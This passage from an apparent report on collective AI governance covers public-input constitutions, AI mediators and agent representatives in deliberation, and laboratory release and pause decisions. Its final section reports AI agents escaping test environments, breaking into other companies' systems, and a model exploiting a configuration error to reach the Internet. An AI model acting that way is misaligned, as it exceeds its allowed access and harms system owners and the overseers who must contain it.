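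Training was probably the slow stage. One person can cast thirty-four votes in less than an hour, and a thousand people can vote at the same time. But the first models were trained so strongly toward harmlessness that one answered "hey" by apologizing for its earlier inappropriate responses, and Anthropic had to reduce the weight of the harmlessness data and train again. It also used the same training prompts for the public's constitution and its own, and noticed too late that some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. The researchers doubted they could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method.

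With the European standards for the AI Act, by contrast, the slow part was getting people to agree on a text. A company could repeat the vote for every new generation of its models without much delay, but Anthropic apparently hasn't. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

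In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project hoped that communities around the world would train models on their own principles and that companies would build such processes into their main models. No large laboratory appears to have released a model whose rules the public chose.

### OpenAI's experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and nearly a thousand teams applied. One winning team collected judgments on particular cases instead of general principles, and another had a language model write statements on the participants' behalf. In January 2024 OpenAI reported on the ten projects and said it would set up a team to continue the work.

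The company also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to run a Polis-style process with a thousand Americans. According to the project's *Alignment Assemblies*, more than 300 of them volunteered for follow-up conversations, and participants wrote the five most popular statements, although the organisers had supplied more statements than the public did.

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. While preparing a later version, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how OpenAI's models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

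LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the public and OpenAI agreed on 80% of judgments and that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. The 80% is more impressive than it sounds, because the test questions came from the parts of the Model Spec that people could reasonably see as matters of opinion, such as fairness and how to present different points of view.

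OpenAI refused some of what participants wanted. It would not allow political material tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of large-scale personalised persuasion. It also put off custom erotica for adults, saying it agreed in principle but needed to do more research first.

In a follow-up to the 2025 survey, OpenAI asked people which criteria a good answer should meet. They rated each criterion from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this), and they could add their own. Other participants never saw the added criteria, so each was rated only by its author. On Polis, a participant's idea can gain the support of the rest of the group, but a click on "agree" doesn't record how strongly people feel, as these ratings do.

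OpenAI's 2025 survey measured opinion about an existing document, while Anthropic's participants started with an almost empty list. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. OpenAI's approach is easier to repeat, and the company can use the results without training a separate model, but people asked about a company's rules will mostly comment on the subjects the company thought of.

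### Participation without power

Critics had described the main weakness of such projects before any of them began. Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to look accountable but gives them no say in the result. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), argued that including people in a system is different from letting them take part in decisions about it. Participatory design began with researchers who sided with trade unions, whereas in these experiments the company pays for the process and can ignore the outcome.

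The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledged in 2023 that most participatory processes, including its own, were "advisory" and created little accountability, and that work remained to tie the public's input to outcomes. It argues that companies will only get used to consulting people if somebody starts, even imperfectly. That was a fair argument for a first experiment, but it becomes weaker every year the processes stay advisory.

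Anthropic published the statements and votes from its public input project, along with a list of its own judgment calls, so outsiders could recalculate the scores and dispute the threshold. One principle reached a model that millions of people used. OpenAI changed its rules and gave reasons for the requests it refused. An IETF chair must do much the same when a group addresses an objection without accommodating it. However, the participants in these projects had nobody to appeal to. With little extra effort, a company could go further by promising in advance to adopt every statement above a threshold or publish its reasons for leaving one out.

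Companies also chose the questions. In the process the Collective Intelligence Project ran with OpenAI, the moderators listed "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" as an example of a statement nobody could act on. This was reasonable if the aim was to write rules for a chatbot, but it kept opposition to AI itself out of the results. The organisers then reported that the public was far less divided about AI than policymakers were.

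Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list the decisions in AI development that could use collective input: whether to build the system at all, which training data to use, how to label it, how to design the network and what to reward in training. Anthropic's participants influenced only the last of these. Few members of the public could judge a network design, but Bachmann and colleagues point out that people can have preferences about its effects, such as energy use, and that organisations with technical knowledge could represent them. BigScience came closer to this because its volunteers helped choose the languages and the data.

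The samples were better than those in most open processes, where only people with spare time and a strong interest turn up. Anthropic's sample was still not fully representative, because the survey company couldn't balance it by race and the screening questions excluded everyone who hadn't been reading and talking about generative AI. In early 2023 about four in ten Americans hadn't heard of ChatGPT, and many of them now deal with chatbots when they contact a bank or a doctor's surgery. OpenAI's 2025 survey included people from more than 50 countries of origin, according to LLMBase, but with a thousand participants that averages about 20 per country, too few to show what people from any one country want.

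The rules would be vague even with a perfect sample. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response that "has the most good qualities" or, elsewhere, the one that is "as smart as possible". Such rules score well because hardly anyone would vote against them, but they give the grader model almost no guidance. Contested statements score badly. Two of the organisers' opening statements were about whether the AI should put the common good before individual rights or the reverse. The groups disagreed, so both statements dropped out, and the public constitution doesn't settle the question. The model still has to respond when a user asks whether the state should force people to be vaccinated, and its response then depends on the rest of its training. The company controls that training, so it decides by default when the public disagrees.

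General principles can also hide disagreement. Nearly everybody wants an AI to be fair, but they may disagree about whether a CV-screening tool that recommends 30% of men and 24% of women is fair. Huang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest asking people to judge particular answers, as OpenAI later did. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Some principles were specific, such as the one about disabilities and another that told the model not to let users get around its rules by claiming that it was in training.

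Whether people accept a group decision they disagree with depends partly on how the group reached it. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested this with 181 paid online participants. Some had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and their views on work. Some could explore a chart of other people's predicted opinions, click on a person, and hear that person describe the experiences behind their view. Everyone then saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, on questions such as a $30 minimum wage. People who used the chart thought the decisions more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood the other side better, but they weren't consistently more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them.

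The result gives companies a practical reason to show participants why others voted differently, which a Polis score doesn't do. It also supports Sloane and colleagues' warning. The chart made the losers more willing to accept the decision without giving them more influence over it, so a company could use the same tool to win consent for rules it had already written. The decisions in the experiment were hypothetical, and people may be less willing to accept a rule that their own chatbot follows every day.

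## AI systems as mediators and representatives in deliberation

Participants in Anthropic's experiment clicked on short statements and could not reply to each other. Exchanging reasons takes much longer, because everyone has to write, read and respond. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) say in *Full-Stack Alignment* that democratic feedback takes years or decades while technology changes quickly.

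Language models could shorten deliberation by acting as mediators or representatives. A *mediator* collects people's opinions and drafts a text they might all accept. People still write and judge for themselves, so a mediator mainly saves time for whoever runs the discussion. A *representative* takes part on behalf of someone who is absent. This saves the participants' own time, but the group may reach an agreement that the people being represented have never seen.

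### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on questions such as whether the United Kingdom should lower the voting age to 16.

Five people each spend five minutes privately writing an opinion, averaging about 65 words. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements. A second, much smaller model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, predicts how each of the five people would rank the candidates. The program treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time.

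Comparing candidate statements in pairs prevents similar ones from splitting the vote. Suppose three people want to try votes at 16 in local elections and two want to keep the age at 18. Three statements support the trial in slightly different words, and a fourth supports no change. If people could vote only for their favourite, the trial's supporters might give each version one vote, and the fourth statement would win with two. When the statements are compared in pairs, every version of the trial beats the fourth by three to two. Majorities can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three candidates, the Schulze method then disregards the narrowest win.

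The program repeats this process to produce several winning statements. The participants themselves rank these, and the same rule selects one. Each person then writes a private critique of it. The model drafts new statements from the opinions and critiques, the group ranks those, and everyone chooses between the winners of the two rounds. The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. The participants know that a program wrote the statements, and they never talk to one another.

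Participants vote only on the few statements they see, and the smaller model's predictions of their votes determine which statements those are. If the model predicts someone's opinion incorrectly, that person loses influence before the voting starts.

### What people made of the statements

In all, 5,734 adults in the UK took part. To compare the program with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and paid them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the program's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The program wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would compare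 with a professional.

Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the program's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

Criticism improved the statements. In three separate samples, participants chose the revised version over the first 64% to 68% of the time. People might simply prefer the later text, so the researchers gave 245 participants some revisions based on their critiques and others that ignored them. Participants ranked the former higher. The minority gained most from revision. It made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the weight of its opinions rose from 0.29 in the first statement to 0.36 in the revised one.

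People's views also moved slightly closer together. The researchers scored each group by the percentage-point gap between the two sides, so a group split four to one scored 60 and a group split three to two scored 20. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly what would happen if one person changed sides in every fifth group. In about 60% of discussions, participants reported no change in their view. When opinions shifted, they moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority.

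A further 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement, and their views did not converge. Groups did converge when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation causes convergence, whether the mediator is a person or an AI. None of the experiments included a group that discussed the question directly, as most committees do.

In the last test, 200 people met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on scaling up deliberation, describes the whole study's sample as representative, but only these 200 were chosen to match the UK population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and for making asylum easier from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that groups moved in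 the same direction. The groups may have found the same reasons persuasive, or the same model may have influenced them all. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning one way moved further that way. They found no significant link, though they could have missed a small effect.

### What an agreed statement settles

The five people might end up with the statement "Most of us would try letting 16-year-olds vote in local elections, but some of us doubt that people that age can resist pressure from their parents." All five could endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without settling the voting age. Tessler and colleagues accept this, and say people may be endorsing a "settled disagreement", which gives the group shared information for later proposals.

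*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. The Habermas Machine falls short of consensus in practice, because it stops after one round of critiques, whether or not the new statement answers them. A committee could still use it to produce a better draft for debate.

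In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss groups larger than those in the 2024 experiments, where at most five people wrote opinions. With a thousand people, the statements might become short and bland, and nobody could easily check whether the model had invented an opinion. They suggest dividing the thousand into 100 virtual tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. This produces 111 statements, and participants can check the ones closest to them.

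The drawback is that a point can be lost in any of the three rounds of summary. Suppose one resident knows that a planned cycle lane would block the only wheelchair ramp to the library. Her table's statement might mention this, but the final statement has to cover a hundred times as many people, perhaps in the same 125 words. The ramp could be left out because the program predicts what most people will endorse, and most people have never used it.

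The follow-up paper also says that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and suggests showing participants the predictions so they can correct them. This would make the process fairer but take more of the participants' time.

### Whose time a mediator saves

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) argue in *HABERMOLT* that AI mediators speed up the facilitator's work but do not reduce the effort required of participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

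The Habermas Machine's figures support this. If a thousand people each spent 15 minutes on one question, they would spend 250 hours in total. A human mediator would need about four and a half hours to read their opinions at 240 words a minute, so replacing that reading saves less than 2% of the total hours. But the program drafts a statement in seconds, which greatly shortens the wait and could let the group finish in one evening. For a body like JTC 21, whose members wait weeks for the next draft, the shorter wait may be more useful than the saved hours.

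Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a public website, to see what happens when agents also save participants time. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. It then writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate statements, and can add one of its own. The Schulze method picks the current winner from these rankings. The site places each new statement in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next check the discussion.

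Low and colleagues call this lazy consensus, but discussions have no deadline and continue until their creator closes them. Silence also means something different here, because a user who says nothing leaves in place an opinion that an agent wrote in their name.

By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues used these to look for problems.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes on a user were more alike than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions from notes and 0.649 for opinions from interviews, where 1 is the highest possible score. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from notes began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software were just as alike, and longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more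 distinctive. Opinions from notes were probably alike because the model fills gaps in its notes with its own usual answer. The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have had more distinctive views to begin with.

Users could correct all of this, but only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. The site sends users a weekly email asking them to review their agent's riskiest action, so the other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A correction also changes only what the agent does next, so users have to find and fix its old opinions by hand, and these accumulate as the agent joins more discussions.

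The third test compared the site's method with nine other ways of writing a group statement. The only judges were two language models. They rated the site's statements as most representative of the agents, and those from a single model told to be specific as most practical. Their ratings differed on how much representation the specific version lost. One preferred it to a plain summary in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%, so the size of the tradeoff is unclear.

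### A thousand early agreements

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, reports much larger experiments. Each "pluralistic agent" interviews one person and then argues on that person's behalf in a group. Another agent, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy after each round and revises it in response to the next round.

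In the first experiment, a language model also simulated the people, writing life stories for 368 invented Americans and playing their parts in the interviews. Groups of five agents then wrote three to ten short rules for AI swarms, which are large numbers of agents working together. The researchers chose this topic because swarms had recently escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems.

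All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the Policy Writer found that the agents already agreed. Most of the invented people wanted much the same thing to begin with, so this agreement may not show that the policies were good. They found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it 69% of the time in the policy of a group they had no part in. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required a human to approve some kinds of action. Only 35 protected an agent that reports a problem, an idea that Anthis and colleagues single out as innovative.

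The task also made agreement easy. A policy could have ten rules and a group had five agents, so each agent could get two rules without anyone giving anything up. Real rules for swarms involve trade-offs. Requiring a human to approve every purchase slows the swarm down, and a company that sells swarms would probably object, but no one in these discussions had a product to sell.

The same agent wrote the draft and decided the discussion was over. An IETF chair has similar power to declare consensus, but participants can appeal, and someone would probably question a result in which a thousand groups in a row had no remaining objections.

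### How to win a budget

Anthis and colleagues then had agents divide a budget among four priorities, so one side's gain was another's loss. For AI and privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and payment to people for their data. The researchers started 6,000 discussions and kept 5,947, dropping the rest because models refused to discuss biological research.

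A person's influence score measures how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted. It equals 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets. If someone wants 40, 30, 20 and 10% for the four priorities and the group settles on 25% for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the score is 80.

The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and underlying model to test which of these changed the outcome. The clearest figures come from a follow-up of 6,000 discussions that used only Google's Gemini models. The final budget scored 75.0 on average for people whose agents took part and 68.8 for people whose agents were in other groups, so having an agent take part raised the score by about six points. The table shows the effects of the other factors, assuming that each step in message length or cooperation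 has the same effect.

| Change | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| 100-word messages instead of 5-word ones | 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating the preferred budget in numbers | 2.5 |
| Stating it in exaggerated numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |
| Structured logic instead of personal stories | none |

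Having an agent write long messages gave its user an additional gain more than half as large as the gain from having an agent at all. The style of argument made no difference. Instructions to write long messages also helped in the main experiment, which used models from five companies, but the choice of model mattered more. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least.

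The Policy Writer gave more of the budget to people whose messages were longer, an advantage that an IETF chair is supposed to discount. Anthis and colleagues point out that some people have more detailed views and deserve longer messages, but anyone can tell an agent to be long-winded and stubborn. If only some people do this, the others lose out without knowing why, and if everyone does, the advantage disappears and the discussion takes longer. People who can pay for a better model would also get a larger share of the budget.

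The organisers can easily fix some of this by setting a word limit, rotating the speaking order and running every agent on the same model. But a shared model would make the agents' opinions more alike, which was already a problem on Habermolt. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents assigned different political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated.

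### What 746 people thought of their agents

The last experiment had real participants, 746 Americans recruited online with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each divided an AI safety budget under three conditions, in random order and with a different topic each time. In *direct discussion*, the person argued with four AI agents playing invented people. With *pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the same kind of discussion. With a *single AI*, one model interviewed the person, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

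People rated direct discussion 7.6 on a ten-point scale, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. Recovering 100% would mean that people liked being represented as much as taking part.

The 68% comes from the most favourable of three measures of satisfaction. By the effect sizes in the same paper, agents recovered about 58% of the gap when people compared the three processes directly, and 40% in people's ratings during the discussions. The fairness result is stronger because the remaining difference between agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

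Most participants said that their agent had represented them accurately. Those with less cooperative agents were happier with being represented, which gives developers a reason to make agents stubborn. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and another found it hard to keep up with the bots in direct discussion. Four in five were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

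The experiment provides little evidence about real decisions. The budgets were hypothetical, so participants had no money at stake and didn't have to live with the result. Each group had only one human, so even "direct discussion" was between a person and software. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to being represented by an agent. The study also did not test the uses its researchers think are most promising for agents, such as technical subjects that take training to understand and private information that companies can't share. People can also be satisfied with an agent that gets them a worse budget than they would have got themselves.

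### What people lose by staying away

The case for AI agents is strongest when people would otherwise not participate. Hardly anyone has time to follow JTC 21, the TLS mailing list and a laboratory's rules for its chatbot, but an agent could follow all three using only some computing.

But people gain more from a discussion than its result. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that deliberation is inherently slow because people need time to understand other views and change their own. They would use AI to translate, summarise and help people express themselves, and leave the thinking to the participants. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the Habermas Machine, likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

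Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested wording. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents put their case, though neither changed position on the policy. Agents talking to each other can't have that effect on people who aren't there. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, treat finding consensus as a skill that people learn by practice. They asked 44 students to write policies that would win wide support. Students who could hear recordings of people explaining why they agreed or disagreed reported understanding other views better than students who saw only the predicted support, and their policies acknowledged more points of view. The study was small and relied partly on the students' own reports.

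Anthis and colleagues found a smaller loss than these arguments might suggest. People changed their preferred budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average after direct discussion and by 13.9 after being represented. But a changed budget doesn't show that someone understood the reasons for it, and some of the change may come simply from answering the same question twice.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that certain groups are much less willing to accept AI in deliberation. If those groups stay away, a process meant to include more people could leave out those who distrust it.

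Agents would be safer to use if they could raise objections but not agree to anything. For example, an agent reading the TLS mailing list for a bank could have warned the bank in July 2014 that the working group was dropping RSA, in time for the bank to object. If such an agent is wrong, its user wastes a few minutes reading the warning. An agent that wrongly agrees does more damage, because nobody finds out until the standard is in use. A company could still flood a working group with objections from hundreds of agents, so the group would need to require a person to confirm each objection before anyone has to answer it.

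## Release and pause decisions at AI laboratories

An AI laboratory can decide in a day whether to keep training a model or release it, because very few people have to agree. Staff test the model and give advice, and then an executive or a small committee decides. The largest laboratories publish safety frameworks that assign these roles and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, beyond which a model needs extra safeguards.

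### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI reduced its thresholds to two in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). A model is rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

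Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it. This resembles the advice process because the group advises and one person decides.

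Outsiders can't easily judge how independent the advice is. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI did not name the advisory group's members when it published the framework. Some of them may also run teams that want the model released. The board committee is easier to assess because its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left it in 2024. The advisers also depend on the people who run the tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

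Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment together and told the board before going ahead. Anthropic had also pledged to stop training a model if it crossed a threshold and the company could not be certain it would be safe, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

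Suppose four laboratories each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident this year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one laboratory stops, the chance falls to 5.9%, so the public still bears three-quarters of the risk while that laboratory gives up its whole business. The public gains even less if the laboratory that stops is the most careful one. If its risk is 1% and each of the others has a 3% risk, the total falls only from 9.6% to 8.7%. Every laboratory can use this argument to justify continuing, and if they all do, none will stop.

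*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes. Each report covers the overall risk and the *marginal risk*, which is the risk Anthropic's models add to that already posed by other companies' models. Anthropic can report that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still proceed. However, if its justification relies partly on marginal risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers.

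Requiring two approvals is sensible here because the argument that rivals are doing it anyway is easy to abuse. OpenAI also takes rivals' actions into account, but does not name a second body that must agree. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if another company had already released a similar one.

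Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a threshold goes on general release only after one of the company's internal councils finds its *safety case* adequate. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind adds that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

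### Whose agreement counts

The three companies have different defaults. Google DeepMind does not release a model above a threshold until a council approves it. OpenAI also withholds a model rated High by default, but its chief executive can overrule the advisers and decide that the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic used to stop by default, but can now continue if it explains why.

None of the three laboratories needs broad agreement to stop. A chief executive can halt a training run alone, while a tester who thinks the run is dangerous can only try to persuade the people above. Only going ahead requires agreement, usually among a handful of people whom the company chose.

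These companies keep some record of disagreement. OpenAI documents the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer if they thought the company was breaking its own rules. But such a channel does little for an engineer who believes the company followed every rule and still misjudged the risk. Nobody has to answer a reasoned objection before the company releases a model, so by the test used throughout this report, these companies consult but do not seek consensus.

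Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must also divide responsibility for risk under its Commitment 8. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment and lists four responsibilities. Suppose a laboratory wants to release a model that is good at finding security holes:

- **Ownership.** The head of research, whose team built the model, has to manage the risk.
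- **Support and monitoring.** A risk officer who does not run research or products helps with the tests and checks them.
- **Assurance.** Auditors tell the board whether the first two are doing their jobs.
- **Oversight.** A committee of the board supervises all of it.

The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests compete with training for the same processors. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture, in which people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. A section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the division of responsibility. OpenAI published the document in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law, but says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

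Commitment 8 makes it harder for one manager to hide a bad test result, but the four parties do not have to agree. If the risk officer reports that the tests were inadequate, the executives can disagree and go ahead unless the board stops them. Another part of the Code lets a company proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, so the formal default is to stop, but the company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable.

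### The night before Challenger

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a well-documented case of managers overruling their own experts. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. On 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature in Florida to fall well below freezing overnight. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so hot gas might escape through a joint before the ring closed the gap.

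Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a telephone conference with NASA that evening. On the coldest earlier launch, when the joints were at 53°F (12°C), gas had leaked past the first of two sealing rings, so Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues recommended against launching below that temperature. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed their data and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another NASA official, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

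Thiokol therefore still had a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer argued again for delaying the launch. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and the engineers had no vote. Thiokol then rejoined the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

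Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof had been reversed. Before a launch, contractors normally had to show that their part was ready to fly. That evening the engineers were instead trying to prove that the boosters would fail, which they couldn't do with the data they had. During the call, the default had changed from waiting to launching, though nobody had announced it.

Better analysis might have changed the result. The engineers concentrated on the flights with damaged rings, one of which was on a warm day, so Mulloy could argue that temperature didn't explain the damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights. The rings had shown heat damage on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest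 was about 1 in 300. Thiokol's engineers could have done this calculation with another day.

The commission found that Thiokol's management, urged by Mulloy's NASA centre, had reversed its recommendation against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about the first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), put less weight on pressure that night. She argued that NASA and Thiokol had seen minor ring damage on earlier flights and had gradually come to accept it as normal, so the managers broke no rules by launching. Both accounts can be true, since people used to a warning are easier to persuade.

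OpenAI has divided the work much as Thiokol did, with experts who recommend and executives who are responsible for the business. The Challenger launch decision suggests that the overseers need to see the experts' first recommendation as well as the final one. If the Safety Advisory Group advised against a release and then changed its mind after a private meeting, the board committee would need to know about the original advice. A company should also settle who has to prove what before a deadline raises the stakes. A chair learns very little from asking for objections at the end of a long evening, because people who have just lost the argument tend to stay quiet.

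The decision to launch Challenger differs from a laboratory's decision to release a model in several ways. NASA could have waited a day or two for warmer weather without losing the launch to a competitor, but a laboratory that waits six weeks may lose customers to a rival. The engineers also knew how the O-rings would fail, whereas a laboratory often can't say how a model would cause harm. Unlike a launched shuttle, a model that runs on a company's own computers can be withdrawn, though not once people have downloaded a copy. Finally, NASA alone decided whether to launch, while several laboratories can each release a dangerous model, which exposes everybody to the unilateralist's curse.

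### Five decisions in 2026

When OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra, it was right not to wait for proof that the model had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that tests over the previous few days had led the company to conclude "last night" that it could not rule them out. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI launched Astra with stronger safeguards two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

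OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or held back work several times in 2026:

| Decision | Trigger | Time from trigger to decision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July | At most 29 days | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic pauses some training (August) | Two incidents it reported in late July | At most about a month | Several weeks |
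| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A model got limited Internet access | Same day | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did not reliably keep within its limits in tests | Unclear | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | No incident | None to measure | At least six weeks |

The August pause followed OpenAI's discovery on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version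 of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August.

In September OpenAI acted much faster. A research model exploited a configuration error to reach the Internet, and The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company spotted the problem on 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, so the pause must have begun on the day of the discovery. OpenAI knew the model was its own and had already paused once, whereas in July it first had to work out that the attackers were its own agents.

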